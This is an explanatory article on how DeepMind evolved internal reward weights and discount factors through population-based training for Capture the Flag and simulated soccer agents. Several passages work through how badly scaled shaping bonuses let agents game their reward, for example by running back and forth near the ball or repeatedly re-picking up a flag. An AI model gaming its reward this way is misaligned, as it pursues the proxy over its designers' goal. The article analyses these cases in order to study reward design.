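# Learned internal rewards and population-based training in DeepMind's Capture the Flag and simulated soccer agents

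## Why did agents that play to win need other rewards to learn from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. Usually a person decides beforehand what earns reward and how much. In 2018 and 2019 DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, instead trained teams of game-playing agents, each of which learned from its own internal reward, a running score for events such as picking up a flag or running at a ball. A slower, evolutionary process across the population of agents adjusted how much each event counted, based on which agents won matches.

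*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) described agents that played Capture the Flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena, a 1999 first-person shooter. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to soccer between simple simulated bodies. Both groups of researchers wanted agents that win, but rewarding only wins causes problems because of how reinforcement learning works and how long the matches last.

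### Policy, reward and return

At each time step an agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, which in both projects was a neural network. After the action comes a reward, a single number that is very often zero. The agent's aim is a large return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

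Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return.

Broadly, the learning algorithm compares the return that followed an action with the return the agent had predicted, then changes the network to make actions that turned out better than predicted more likely. Over many matches, the policy moves towards higher returns. The designer's purpose affects training only through the reward, so if the reward measures something slightly different from what the designer wanted, the agent will get better at that instead.

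### The two games

The Capture the Flag agents trained in two-against-two matches on randomly generated maps. Each team has a base with a flag in it. A player picks up the opposing flag by touching it, and scores a capture by carrying it home and touching its own flag, which must be at its base at that moment. Players can also tag opponents with a gadget that fires discs. A tagged player drops any flag it is carrying and reappears at its own base after a delay. If a player touches its own team's dropped flag, the flag returns to base at once, but an opponent can still pick it up before then. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

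An agent saw the game from its own position, much as a human player does, but at only 84 by 84 pixels. It acted 15 times a second, or 4,500 times a match, each time choosing one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging.

Soccer was also two against two, but matches were shorter, ending at the first goal or after 45 seconds. Each player was a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. It could accelerate forwards or backwards, turn, and jump, and it kicked the ball by spinning so that an arm struck it. Players passed through one another, so there were no fouls, and an automatic throw-in returned the ball when it left the pitch. Instead of pixels, the agent received 93 numbers describing its own movement and the positions of the ball, the goals and the other players. It chose a new action every 0.05 seconds, or up to 900 in a match.

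### One result for 4,500 actions

A reward based only on the match result gives a Capture the Flag agent +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw, with nothing before the match ends. Jaderberg and colleagues considered this reward too sparse, meaning too infrequent, to learn from, and an agent they trained on it learned nothing.

Agents that played to win needed other rewards partly because discounting made the match result almost negligible during the first four minutes. The agents' discount factor was 0.99, so at the first step of a 4,500-step match, the prospect of winning added only about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ to the return. A win was worth about 0.0001 a minute before the end and about 0.22 ten seconds before the end, and it passed one half only with less than five seconds left.

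A discount factor closer to 1 would stop the discounted reward from vanishing, but the agent would still have to work out which actions caused the result, a problem called credit assignment. With no discounting, all 4,500 actions in a won match would get equal credit, including any that did not help. The result also depends on a teammate and two opponents, so a good player can lose and a bad one can win, and only a very large number of matches could average this out. A network that starts by acting more or less at random is also unlikely to find the opposing base, take the flag and bring it home, so its early matches would give it little evidence of which actions were better.

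Soccer is easier in one respect, because a match has 900 actions rather than the 4,500 in Capture the Flag. But it ends at the first goal, so each player sees at most one goal per match, for or against. Liu and colleagues noted that an agent exploring at random in this kind of physical simulation will often be very unlikely to find a rare reward.

### Shaping rewards and the 1999 theorem

The usual remedy is a shaping reward, an extra and more frequent reward for something that ought to help. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) applied the technique to an agent that had to keep a bicycle upright and then ride it to a goal. In Capture the Flag, shaping rewards could be based on Quake's existing points, which give a player 1 for picking up the flag and 6 for capturing it. For soccer, Liu and colleagues had to invent shaping rewards.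 One of them rewarded a player at every step by its speed toward the ball, with negative values counted as zero so that backing away was not penalized.

Such a bonus gives a beginner something to learn from in its first seconds of play, but the agent may learn to collect the bonus for its own sake. In an invented example, a goal is worth 1, and a player that runs back and forth near the ball averages a speed bonus of 1 per step, which is multiplied by some weight in its internal reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, an unbroken stream of 1s is worth about 100. Any weight above about 0.01 therefore makes running back and forth until time runs out worth more than scoring now, since a goal ends the match and the bonuses with it. Liu and colleagues said their own shaping rewards would produce degenerate behaviour if badly scaled.

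Is there a kind of bonus that cannot do this? Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave an exact answer. Assign to every state s of the world a number Φ(s), its potential, which may be any function at all. The safe bonuses are those that amount to a difference in potential between one state and the next. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* write the bonus for a move from state s to state s′ as

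F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is safe because the bonuses cancel when they are added up over a whole match with the usual discounting. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and later terms cancel in the same way. If the potential is zero once the match is over, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the match began. The bonuses therefore change every policy's total by the same amount, and whichever policy was best before is still best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves the converse. Without further knowledge of the task, any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy look best.

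The bonus for running at the ball fails this test. If one player stands still while another repeatedly runs a few metres at the ball and back to where both started, a bonus built from a potential would give both the same total. Liu and colleagues' bonus gives the first nothing and rewards the second on every approach. It would be closer to the safe kind if it deducted as much for retreating as it gave for advancing, but it would still depend on the player's speed and not on the gap to the ball, so a player could keep earning it by chasing a ball that rolled away just as fast. Quake's points have a similar flaw. A player who picks up the flag, loses it to a tag and picks it up again scores 1 point for each pickup, with no deduction for the loss.

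A bonus that fails the test isn't necessarily harmful, but it loses the guarantee that Ng and colleagues proved. They proved it for a single decision-maker, whereas each of these games had four agents learning at once. Bonuses that pass the test don't always help much either. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary shaping with the potential-based kind on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based kind sped up learning only marginally, although it was much less sensitive to scaling.

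### Rewards that differ from the goal

An older line of research makes use of the difference between an agent's reward and its goal. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could take place when natural selection was the only feedback. They simulated creatures in an artificial world and found that evolution and learning together were better than either alone at producing populations that lasted to the end of the simulation. The creatures were never told during their lives whether they were doing well, so evolution had to supply the signal they learned from.

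Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a definition. They separated the reward, from which an agent learns, from fitness, by which an observer judges its whole life. Fitness can be any score at all. The optimal reward is then the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

r* = the reward function r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the history of an agent that learns from r in an environment drawn at random, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E stands for the average over environments and histories. The fitness score itself is one candidate for r, but nothing in the definition requires it to win.

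Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on an agent that lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Many of the reward functions led to more fitness than any that rewarded eating alone, and all of these penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, with the best result at 0.04 on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1. Some other reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent kept drinking and ate too seldom. The reward reflected something true in every environment, that water is worth having, while each agent learned for itself where the water was.

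*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reported a much wider gap in a later experiment. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm it could see only when standing on it, and each time it ate, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. Over a life of 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate about 1 worm on average, while a bird that moved at random ate about 60. With the best reward the researchers found, the bird ate about 409. That reward put most of its weight (0.989, against 0.147 for eating) on doing things the bird had not done recently. Because the researchers designed this small world to make a reward for eating alone work badly, the size of the gap is no guide to other tasks. The reason for the gap is more general, though. The bird could not remember where it had already looked,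 and a reward for novelty made up for that.

Singh and colleagues differed from Ng, Harada and Russell, who studied bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged. Such a bonus suits an agent that will eventually find that policy. An agent with a short life, a poor memory or a partial view may never find it, and can do better with a reward that permanently changes what it tries to do. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe a designer who has an objective for evaluating the agent's behaviour and must decide which reward function to build into the agent to guide it.

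DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents fitted that description well. They saw a small part of the map at a time, and their designers judged them by matches won. Jaderberg and colleagues cited both papers on optimal rewards as a source for their internal reward. But they could not copy the search by Singh and colleagues, who had tried every reward function on their list, each over many short simulated lives. Capture the Flag has thirteen kinds of scoring event. Three candidate weights for each would already make about 1.6 million reward functions, and training one agent took about 450,000 matches. The soccer players had fewer weights to set, but no existing point system to take them from. The researchers would have to either choose the weights by hand, with the risks that shaping carries, or find a way to choose them based on match results.

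## How were the reward weights evolved in Capture the Flag?

The researchers selected the weights based on match results, using a method DeepMind already had. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) had shown how to adjust the settings of a learning process during training. For Capture the Flag, a team with several of the same members added each agent's reward weights to those settings.

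### Population-based training

The settings are hyperparameters, numbers that affect how a network learns but that the learning itself does not change. One example is the learning rate, which scales the size of each change to the network. Researchers usually chose hyperparameters in one of two ways. They could do one training run after another, using each result to pick better settings for the next, which works well but takes many times as long as a single run. Or they could start many runs at once with random settings and keep the best, which is quick but uses most of the computing on settings that turn out badly. Either way, the settings normally stayed constant or followed a simple schedule, although a learning rate that suits the start of training may work poorly later.

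Population-based training (PBT) begins like the side-by-side search, with a population of networks that each have their own random settings. Every network then goes through the same cycle many times:

1. The network trains for a while with its current settings.
2. The program measures its performance on the score that the researchers care about.
3. If the network has trained long enough since its last change, the program compares it with others in the population. A network that is behind gives up its own progress and becomes a copy of a better one, settings included.
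4. The program alters the copied settings at random, and training continues from there.

DeepMind (2019) called the altered copy the "progeny" of the better performer. The networks can train without a central process to synchronize them, because each needs only the latest scores and copies of the others. Training the whole population takes about as long as a single run.

In the 2017 reinforcement learning experiments, an agent's score was its average reward over its last ten episodes (complete games or attempts). An agent had to play 1 to 10 million steps between chances to copy another. Jaderberg and colleagues tried two rules for copying. Under the first, an agent copied a randomly chosen agent only if that agent's average reward was higher and a statistical test confirmed the difference. Under the second, an agent in the bottom fifth of the population copied one from the top fifth. The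 program changed a setting by multiplying it by 1.2 or 0.8.

A toy problem in the same paper shows why this can work when the learner has no access to the score that matters. The aim is to maximise

Q = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²)

which reaches its highest value, 1.2, when both θ₀ and θ₁ are zero. The learner can't use this formula and can only improve a substitute,

Q̂ = 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²)

where h₀ and h₁ are settings. Two learners start at θ₀ = θ₁ = 0.9, one with h₀ = 1 and h₁ = 0, the other with the two values swapped. Each drives one of its numbers to zero, gets no signal about the other number, and ends with a true score of about 0.4. When the weaker learner copied the stronger one every four steps and then slightly changed its settings, the pair reached the true maximum. Most of the improvement came from the copying. Here h₀ and h₁ do the job of reward weights, since they determine what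 the learner tries to increase, while Q, like a match result, only decides which learner to copy.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with random search using the same number of networks. On fifteen levels of DeepMind Lab, the modified Quake III software that later ran the Capture the Flag matches, agents averaged 106% of a human player's performance with PBT and 93% with random search. The averages were 181% and 147% on four Atari games, and 39% and 36% on six small StarCraft II tasks.

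In further tests on DeepMind Lab, copying good networks without changing their settings helped somewhat, but copying networks and adjusting settings together worked best. Using PBT's final settings from the start of training gave worse results than PBT itself, so the method's advantage came largely from changing the settings during training. This suggests that reward weights might also need to differ between a beginner and an expert.

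Populations of ten or fewer networks gave erratic and sometimes poor results, while 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains. PBT is greedy, meaning it selects networks on current performance and ignores how much they might improve later, and a small population may have too little variety to recover from a bad early choice. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) attributes low performance late in training to the same greediness.

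The 2017 experiments came close to evolving a reward in two places. On Atari, one of the evolved settings was the weight on an internal reward in Feudal Networks, agents in which one part of the network sets goals for another. In machine translation, networks learned from their usual training objective but were selected by their BLEU score. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones, and training usually cannot optimise it directly. Capture the Flag combined the two ideas by selecting agents for winning and including the whole reward among the evolved settings.

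### The inner and outer objectives

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote the scheme as two objectives. Number the agents p = 1 to 30. Agent p has a policy π_p, a table w_p of thirteen reward weights, and a set of hyperparameters φ_p. At each step t the game produces a game-points signal ρₜ, which marks an event if one has just happened. The agent's internal reward at that step is w_p(ρₜ), the weight in its table for that event. The inner optimisation, which is reinforcement learning, adjusts the policy to maximise

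J_inner(π_p | w_p) = E[ w_p(ρ₀) + γ w_p(ρ₁) + γ² w_p(ρ₂) + … ]

The outer optimisation, which is PBT, adjusts the reward weights and hyperparameters to maximise

J_outer(w_p, φ_p | Π) = E[ P(agent p's team wins) ]

E is the average over matches, and so over the maps, teammates and opponents that an agent is likely to meet. The bar means "given". J_inner is defined for given reward weights, and J_outer for a given Π, the policies of the whole population. P counts a draw as half a win. In the outer formula, agent p plays the policy that reinforcement learning produces from w_p and φ_p, so the reward weights affect the chance of winning only through what the agent learns from them.

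The inner objective is the discounted return, with the agent's own weights as the rewards. Discounting also shrinks the contribution of events within a match, though far less than that of the result. A capture 20 seconds away is 300 steps off, so at a discount factor of 0.99 it adds only about 5% of its weight to the return. An agent still looking for the flag therefore learns mostly from earlier events, such as the pickup. The outer objective has no discount factor, so a win counts in full however long the match lasts.

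PBT changed the reward weights while the policy was still learning, because finishing reinforcement learning on one table of weights before judging that table, as the formulas literally require, would have been far too slow. As a result, a policy that won matches had learned partly from weights its agent no longer had. Which weights won also depended on Π, which changed as all 30 agents improved.

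Besides the thirteen reward weights, the outer optimisation adjusted eight hyperparameters of the full FTW ("For The Win") agent. These were the learning rate, a setting that keeps the agent's choices varied, the weights of two side tasks that help the network learn to interpret images, and four settings of its two-speed memory network. The discount factor stayed at 0.99 for every agent, so evolution could change how much an event was worth but not how far ahead an agent looked.

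### The thirteen events and their first weights

The researchers gave each good event a positive sign and each bad event a negative one. The table lists these signs beside the points Quake III Arena awards by default.

| Event | Sign | Default Quake points |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent tags the agent while it carries the flag | − | 0 |
| An opponent tags the agent while it has no flag | − | 0 |
| The agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
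| The agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| The agent returns its team's flag | + | 1 |
| A teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| A teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| A teammate returns the team's flag | + | 0 |
| The agent tags an opponent who carries the flag | + | 2 |
| The agent tags an opponent who has no flag | + | 1 |
| The opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents pick up the flag | − | 0 |
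| The opponents return their flag | − | 0 |

Quake's default points are non-zero for only six of the thirteen events, and all six are positive, so an agent that learned from them received no penalty when opponents captured its flag. The comparison agents with fixed reward shaping used these points. The agents with evolved rewards started with a non-zero weight on all thirteen events, and five of those weights were negative. The policy network had no direct access to the events, but it received its own internal reward from the previous step as an input. An event therefore reached it as a number whose size depended on the agent's reward weights.

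To set the first weights, the program drew a random number ε and multiplied it by each event's sign:

initial weight = ε × sign, with ε drawn log-uniformly between 0.1 and 10

ε is drawn log-uniformly, so it is as likely to fall between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10, and half of all draws are below 1.

The notation leaves it unclear whether each agent drew one ε for all thirteen events or a separate ε for each. Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that they sampled the initial weights independently for each agent, and the ε in their formula has no event index, although the weight and the sign both do. Read literally, this gives each agent a single ε. An agent with ε = 2 would then start with +2 for every good event and −2 for every bad one, so a capture would count the same as tagging an opponent. But the formula could also be shorthand for thirteen separate draws.

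Whether the initial weights are drawn once per agent or once per event affects what evolution has to work with. With one draw per agent, all 30 agents begin with the same proportions between events and differ only in overall scale. Scale doesn't change which policy is best, though it does change how strongly rewards drive learning compared with the side tasks. Any later preference for one event over another would have to come from mutation. With one draw per event, the ratio between two weights could start anywhere from 1 to 100 up to 100 to 1. The 30 agents would begin with very different proportions, and selection could make quick progress just by spreading the best of them. Some of the final proportions would then be the result of lucky first draws.

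Equal weights would have removed the gain from repeated pickups that Quake's points allow, but left another flaw. With ε = 2, the agent gets +2 for picking up the flag and −2 when an opponent tags the agent, so repeating the two gains nothing, ignoring discounting. But if the opponents pick up its team's flag (−2), and the agent then tags the carrier (+2) and returns the flag (+2), it ends up 2 better off than if it had guarded the flag successfully. Nothing in the inner objective discourages an agent from letting this happen repeatedly, so only match results could discourage it.

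### Matchmaking and learning

Each match started with a randomly chosen map and one agent drawn at random from the 30. The program then drew three more agents, all different, and favoured those of similar skill. If P is the estimated probability that the first agent beats a given candidate, the program drew that candidate with a probability proportional to

exp( −(P − 0.5)² / (2σ²) ), with σ = 1/6

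This is a bell curve that peaks at an even match. Compared with a candidate of equal skill, the program was about one seventh as likely to draw one that the first agent would beat five times in six, and about one ninetieth as likely to draw one that was certain to win or lose. Agents therefore mostly met others near their own level, which kept results uncertain enough to learn from, but they occasionally met much stronger or weaker ones. The program then assigned the four players to the two teams at random, so an agent's closest rival could be its teammate.

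Up to 1,920 of these matches ran at once. After every 100 steps, or just under seven seconds of play, each match sent every player's observations, actions and internal rewards to a separate program that trained that player's agent. The program updated the agent's network once it had 32 of these 100-step segments. Because the network had often changed slightly since the segments were played, a correction called V-trace adjusted for the difference. Each agent learned from its own point of view and with its own reward weights, so the same capture could be worth 3 to one player and 0.4 to its teammate.

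Each agent's 450,000 or so matches came to two billion steps, a little over four years of play.

### Ratings for teams

To compare agents, the program needed an estimate of how likely one was to beat another. Chess players use the Elo rating, in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance of a win. Capture the Flag has teams, so Jaderberg and colleagues assumed that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings:

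P(blue beats red) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the sum of the blue players' ratings minus the sum of the red players' ratings. The program fitted the ratings to the results of the training matches, counting each draw as half a win.

For the evolutionary step, the program compared a team of two copies of one agent with a team of two copies of another. If the two agents are 100 points apart, D is −200 for the weaker team, and its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 24%. In a one-against-one game such as chess, the weaker player would have a 36% chance, because the 100-point gap counts only once.

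Two copies of the same agent never played together in training, since all four players in a match were different agents. The 24% is therefore an extrapolation from mixed teams, and it depends on the assumption that teammates' skills add up. Two agents that both run for the flag and never defend might do worse together than their ratings predict, while two that divide the work well might do better. A single number per agent can't represent either case. The program could measure how much an agent helped whichever teammates it got, which is close to the outer objective.

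### Copying, mutation and burn-in

The program periodically compared each agent with another chosen at random. If it replaced an agent, it gave that agent the other's policy, reward table and all hyperparameters. Because the policy and table were copied together, the new copy began with reward weights close to those its policy had learned from.

The program then mutated the copied values. Each had a 5% chance of changing, and a value that changed went up or down by 20%. A weight of 2.0 on picking up the flag, for example, would usually stay at 2.0 but could become 2.4 or 1.6. The one exception was the time scale of the slower part of the memory network, which the program drew afresh from the whole numbers 5 to 19.

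With thirteen reward weights, about 51% of copies (0.95¹³) change none of them and another 35% change exactly one. Only about one copy in seven changes two or more, so most copies had either the same rewards as before or a single altered weight.

Doubling a weight takes about four 20% increases, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. Each copy has only a 2.5% chance of an increase in any particular weight, so without selection a single line of descent would need about 160 copies on average to collect four. Selection can speed this up, because when one of the 30 agents gets a helpful change and starts winning, others copy it and can add further changes.

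After each mutation, an agent's settings could not change again for a burn-in period of 1,000 matches, or about 4.5 million steps and 1,400 network updates. This gave reinforcement learning time to adapt the policy to the new weights. Jaderberg and colleagues had used periods of 1 to 10 million steps in their 2017 reinforcement learning experiments. The burn-in also limited each agent to at most about 450 rounds of evolution over 450,000 matches.

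Even in that many rounds, weights can move a long way by chance. If an agent copied and mutated at all 450 opportunities, each of its weights would change about 22 times. Even if those changes had no effect on winning, a weight would end up between a quarter and 1.7 times its starting value in roughly two cases out of three. The range lies mostly below 1 because a step up followed by a step down leaves 96% of the original value (1.2 × 0.8). A weight that doubled or halved in a single agent is therefore weak evidence that selection favoured the change.

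Mutation multiplied a weight by 0.8 or 1.2, so it could change the weight's size but never its sign. A weight could not reach exactly zero either, though eleven downward steps would shrink it to less than a tenth of its starting value. Evolution could therefore make the reward for tagging an opponent negligible, but could not turn it into a penalty, even if tagging was a mistake in some phase of training. It also could not add a reward for an event outside the original thirteen, such as guarding the base. The earlier search by Singh and colleagues tried both positive and negative values, and found that thirst should carry a penalty.

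People selected the thirteen signals used in the inner optimisation and labelled them as good or bad. Evolution replaced the choice of how much each signal should count, which is the hardest part of shaping to get right by hand. The learned weights therefore removed only part of the manual reward shaping, although Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that they removed the need for it. In *Capture the Flag*, a public account of the work, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) wrote that the agents learned everything from "a single reinforcement signal per match". That describes the outer optimisation, which used only wins, losses and draws.

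### The 70% threshold

One detail of the copying rule doesn't make sense as written. According to Jaderberg and colleagues, the program estimated the chance that a team of the first agent would beat a team of the second. If that chance was "less than 70%", the "losing agent" copied the better one.

Read literally, the 70% condition makes an agent copy others that are no better than itself. Two equal agents each have a 50% chance of winning, so each would copy the other. An agent rated 50 points above its opponent would have a 64% chance, and it would still replace its policy with the weaker one. Only an agent about 74 or more points ahead would keep its own policy, so the population would repeatedly lose its best members.

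The words "losing" and "better" rule this out, but under that reading the 70% threshold has no effect. The weaker agent in any pair has at most a 50% chance of winning, so it would always copy the stronger one. The threshold makes sense if an agent copies another only when the other has at least a 70% chance of beating it, which would require the agent to be about 74 points behind. This is probably the intended rule. Both copying rules in the 2017 reinforcement learning experiments let an agent copy only from a better one, and one of them also required the difference to pass a statistical test. A 70% threshold would similarly prevent small rating errors from triggering a copy.

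The wording comes from the 2018 preprint. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) later published a journal version in *Science*, *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, and its supplement may give a corrected rule. The difference matters for repeating the experiment because the rule determines how often agents copy, and therefore how quickly the weights can change. If the weaker of two agents always copies, about half of all comparisons lead to a copy, and an agent compared once per burn-in would go through about 225 rounds of mutation instead of 450. If copying required a 74-point rating gap, agents would go through even fewer rounds once their ratings were close, and the population would stay more varied.

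## What did the simulated soccer agents do differently?

Liu and colleagues kept Capture the Flag's two levels of training, using a population of 32 agents with reward weights on four signals. In the full soccer system, each signal also had its own discount factor, which sets how far ahead an agent looks. These discount factors evolved along with the weights, whereas Capture the Flag used a single fixed one.

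### The players and what they observed

The game ran in MuJoCo, a program that simulates how bodies move and collide. Each action was three numbers, which set the player's acceleration, the torque that turned it, and a downward force that made it jump. Each number could take any value within a range, whereas a Capture the Flag agent picked its actions from a fixed list. *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (Samtani, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar, 2021) used the same game but fixed the third number at zero, partly because the robots in real soccer leagues could not jump.

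Besides positions, the 93 observed numbers included the ball's velocity and spin and the velocity and orientation of the other three players. They did not include those players' identities, so an agent could not tell directly whether it faced a strong opponent or a weak one. A small network converted the numbers for each of the other players into 16 values. The agent's main network received only the maximum, minimum and mean of each value across the three players, so the order in which the input listed them made no difference.

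Every match began with the players and the ball at random positions. The pitch ranged from 20 by 15 metres to 28 by 21 metres in training, always with the same proportions, and measured 24 by 18 metres in tests. When a player kicked the ball out, an automatic throw-in moved it a small random distance towards the centre, without penalising the player.

### Four reward signals

The full system had four signals:

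- **Goal:** a reward when the player's team scores.
- **Conceded goal:** a penalty when the other team scores.
- **Speed to ball:** the bonus for running at the ball, which never falls below zero.
- **Ball speed to goal:** the part of the ball's velocity that points at the centre of the opponents' goal.

The internal reward at each step was their weighted sum:

r = α₁ × goal + α₂ × conceded goal + α₃ × speed to ball + α₄ × ball speed to goal

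The α's are the reward weights, which evolved as they had in Capture the Flag. Scoring and conceding had separate weights, so an agent could evolve to weight one more heavily than the other, which a single reward for the match result would not have allowed. None of the four signals rewarded passing, running into space or staying back to defend. Liu and colleagues described their shaping rewards as not in themselves conducive to cooperation, so teamwork could develop only through its effect on the signals and on who won.

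The signal for the ball's speed towards the goal is harder to exploit by going back and forth than the one for the player's speed, provided that the ball signal can go negative. Liu and colleagues mentioned a floor at zero only for the player's speed. At 20 steps a second, with speed in metres per second, each metre the ball travels towards the goal adds 20 to the undiscounted total and each metre back subtracts 20, however fast the ball moves. A ball that rolls five metres forward and five back therefore adds nothing overall. This is almost a difference in potential, the kind of bonus that Ng, Harada and Russell proved safe. The match isn't exact because of discounting and because throw-ins move the ball without changing anyone's reward.

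Samtani and colleagues set their rewards by hand and chose a safer signal for approaching the ball. Their players gained reward for getting closer to it and lost the same amount for moving away. Players also lost 0.1 at each step, and a goal was worth a tenth of the maximum number of steps in a match. A player therefore lost as much in a scoreless match as by conceding a goal, which discouraged players from running around until time ran out. Liu and colleagues had no such deduction and relied on evolution to keep the speed bonus from becoming too important.

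### A discount factor for each signal

With a single discount factor, an agent that looks far enough ahead to value a goal later in the match also counts every speed bonus it could collect until then. Liu and colleagues avoided this by discounting each signal separately. Writing r_j,t for signal j at step t, the agent learned to maximise

J = E[ Σ_j α_j × (r_j,0 + γ_j r_j,1 + γ_j² r_j,2 + …) ]

Σ_j sums over the four signals, and γ_j is the discount factor for signal j. If all four discount factors are equal, the expression is the ordinary discounted return on the weighted sum of the signals.

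A discount factor γ corresponds to a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the same total as 1/(1 − γ) steps of undiscounted reward. Dividing the horizon by 20 converts it to seconds of soccer. The discount factors in this table are illustrations, not the ones that evolved.

| Discount factor | Horizon in steps | Horizon in seconds | Value now of a reward of 1 in 2 seconds | Value now of a reward of 1 in 20 seconds |
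|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 0.13 | about 0.000000001 |
| 0.975 | 40 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.00004 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.018 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

An agent could use a discount factor of 0.95 or 0.975 for its speed to the ball and 0.999 for goals. It would then chase the ball mainly for the reward over the next second or two, while a goal 20 seconds away would keep two thirds of its value.

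Suppose a player can either run at the ball for a whole 45-second match, at an average speed of 1, or set up a goal that takes 20 seconds and earns no speed bonus on the way. The goal gives a reward of 1, and the weight on speed to the ball is w. With a discount factor of 0.99 for both signals, the discounted value of the chase is 100w and that of the goal is 0.018, so the player prefers the goal only if w is below about 0.0002. With 0.999 for both, the values are 594w and 0.67, and the limit rises to about 0.001. With 0.95 for the chase and 0.999 for the goal, the values are 20w and 0.67, and the limit rises to about 0.03.

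Evolution could also make chasing less attractive by lowering its weight, but that would shrink the bonus for the next second as much as for the rest of the match, and a beginner would lose the incentive that leads it to the ball. A short horizon keeps that immediate incentive and removes most of the reason to prolong the chase.

These horizons depend on how often a player acts. EnvPool's *DeepMind Control Locomotion*, a reimplementation of DeepMind's released soccer environment, has a control step of 0.025 seconds, half the length in the 2019 experiments. A match lasts up to 1,800 steps. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 2.5 seconds instead of 5, so agents using the evolved discount factors in this version would have horizons half as long.

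### A value estimate for each signal

The soccer agents learned by an actor-critic method. One network, the actor, is the policy, and a second, the critic, estimates the return that will follow from taking a given action in a given situation. A critic usually learns to make its current estimate equal the current reward plus a discount factor, γ, times its estimate one step later. This rule allows only one discount factor, and the sum of two signals discounted at 0.95 and 0.999 does not generally obey it for any γ.

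The critic in the full system therefore made four estimates, each with its own discount factor, which combine into a total:

Q = α₁Q₁ + α₂Q₂ + α₃Q₃ + α₄Q₄

The actor then learned to choose actions with a high total. Estimates over short horizons are also easier to learn, because the return over the next second depends on far fewer chance events than the return over a whole match.

Separate estimates may also help when evolution changes a weight. If each Q_j leaves out its weight, as in this formula, a 20% change to α₃ immediately gives the correct new total for the current policy, whereas a critic with a single estimate would have to relearn it. Liu and colleagues did not specify whether their estimates included the weights. In either case, changing a signal's discount factor makes its estimate out of date.

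The four estimates also show what an agent expects to gain. In videos on their project page, Liu and colleagues plotted the estimates as bars during play. Early in a match the two speed signals made up most of the total, and once one team had a clear advantage, scoring and conceding made up most of it.

MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed this use further by splitting the value estimate in soft actor-critic, another widely used algorithm, and measuring how much each part of the reward affected an agent's decisions. They used the results to find and fix mistakes in the design of agents and environments. The split version worked about as well as the original algorithm, which suggests that splitting the estimate does little harm to performance by itself.

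### Plans that change with time

Separate discount factors have a drawback that Liu and colleagues did not discuss: the best plan at one moment may no longer be the best plan a moment later. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, showed this with an agent that chooses every day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two returns gives these totals:

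| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent has the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan of the four.

A learning algorithm can make the same mistake. Neither action affects what the agent can do later, so playing today adds 0.2 more than working today, whatever the agent does afterwards. An actor that learns to favour the action with the higher total estimate, as the soccer agents did, would learn to play every day. The equivalent in soccer would be a player who always gains by chasing the ball for one more second before taking up a useful position.

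Pitis proved that the conflict extends beyond this example. When objectives can have different discount factors, no method of combining them satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, including that today's preference about tomorrow's action should match tomorrow's preference. The conflict disappears if the discount factors are equal. It can also be avoided if the reward depends on what the agent has already done, so that, for example, a second day of play earns less than the first.

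The soccer agents had a partial safeguard that the agent in the example lacks. A player that kept putting off useful play would tend to lose matches, and agents with a lower weight on chasing could then replace it. This could only work if the population included such agents and the effect on results was large enough to change the ratings.

### Learning from stored play

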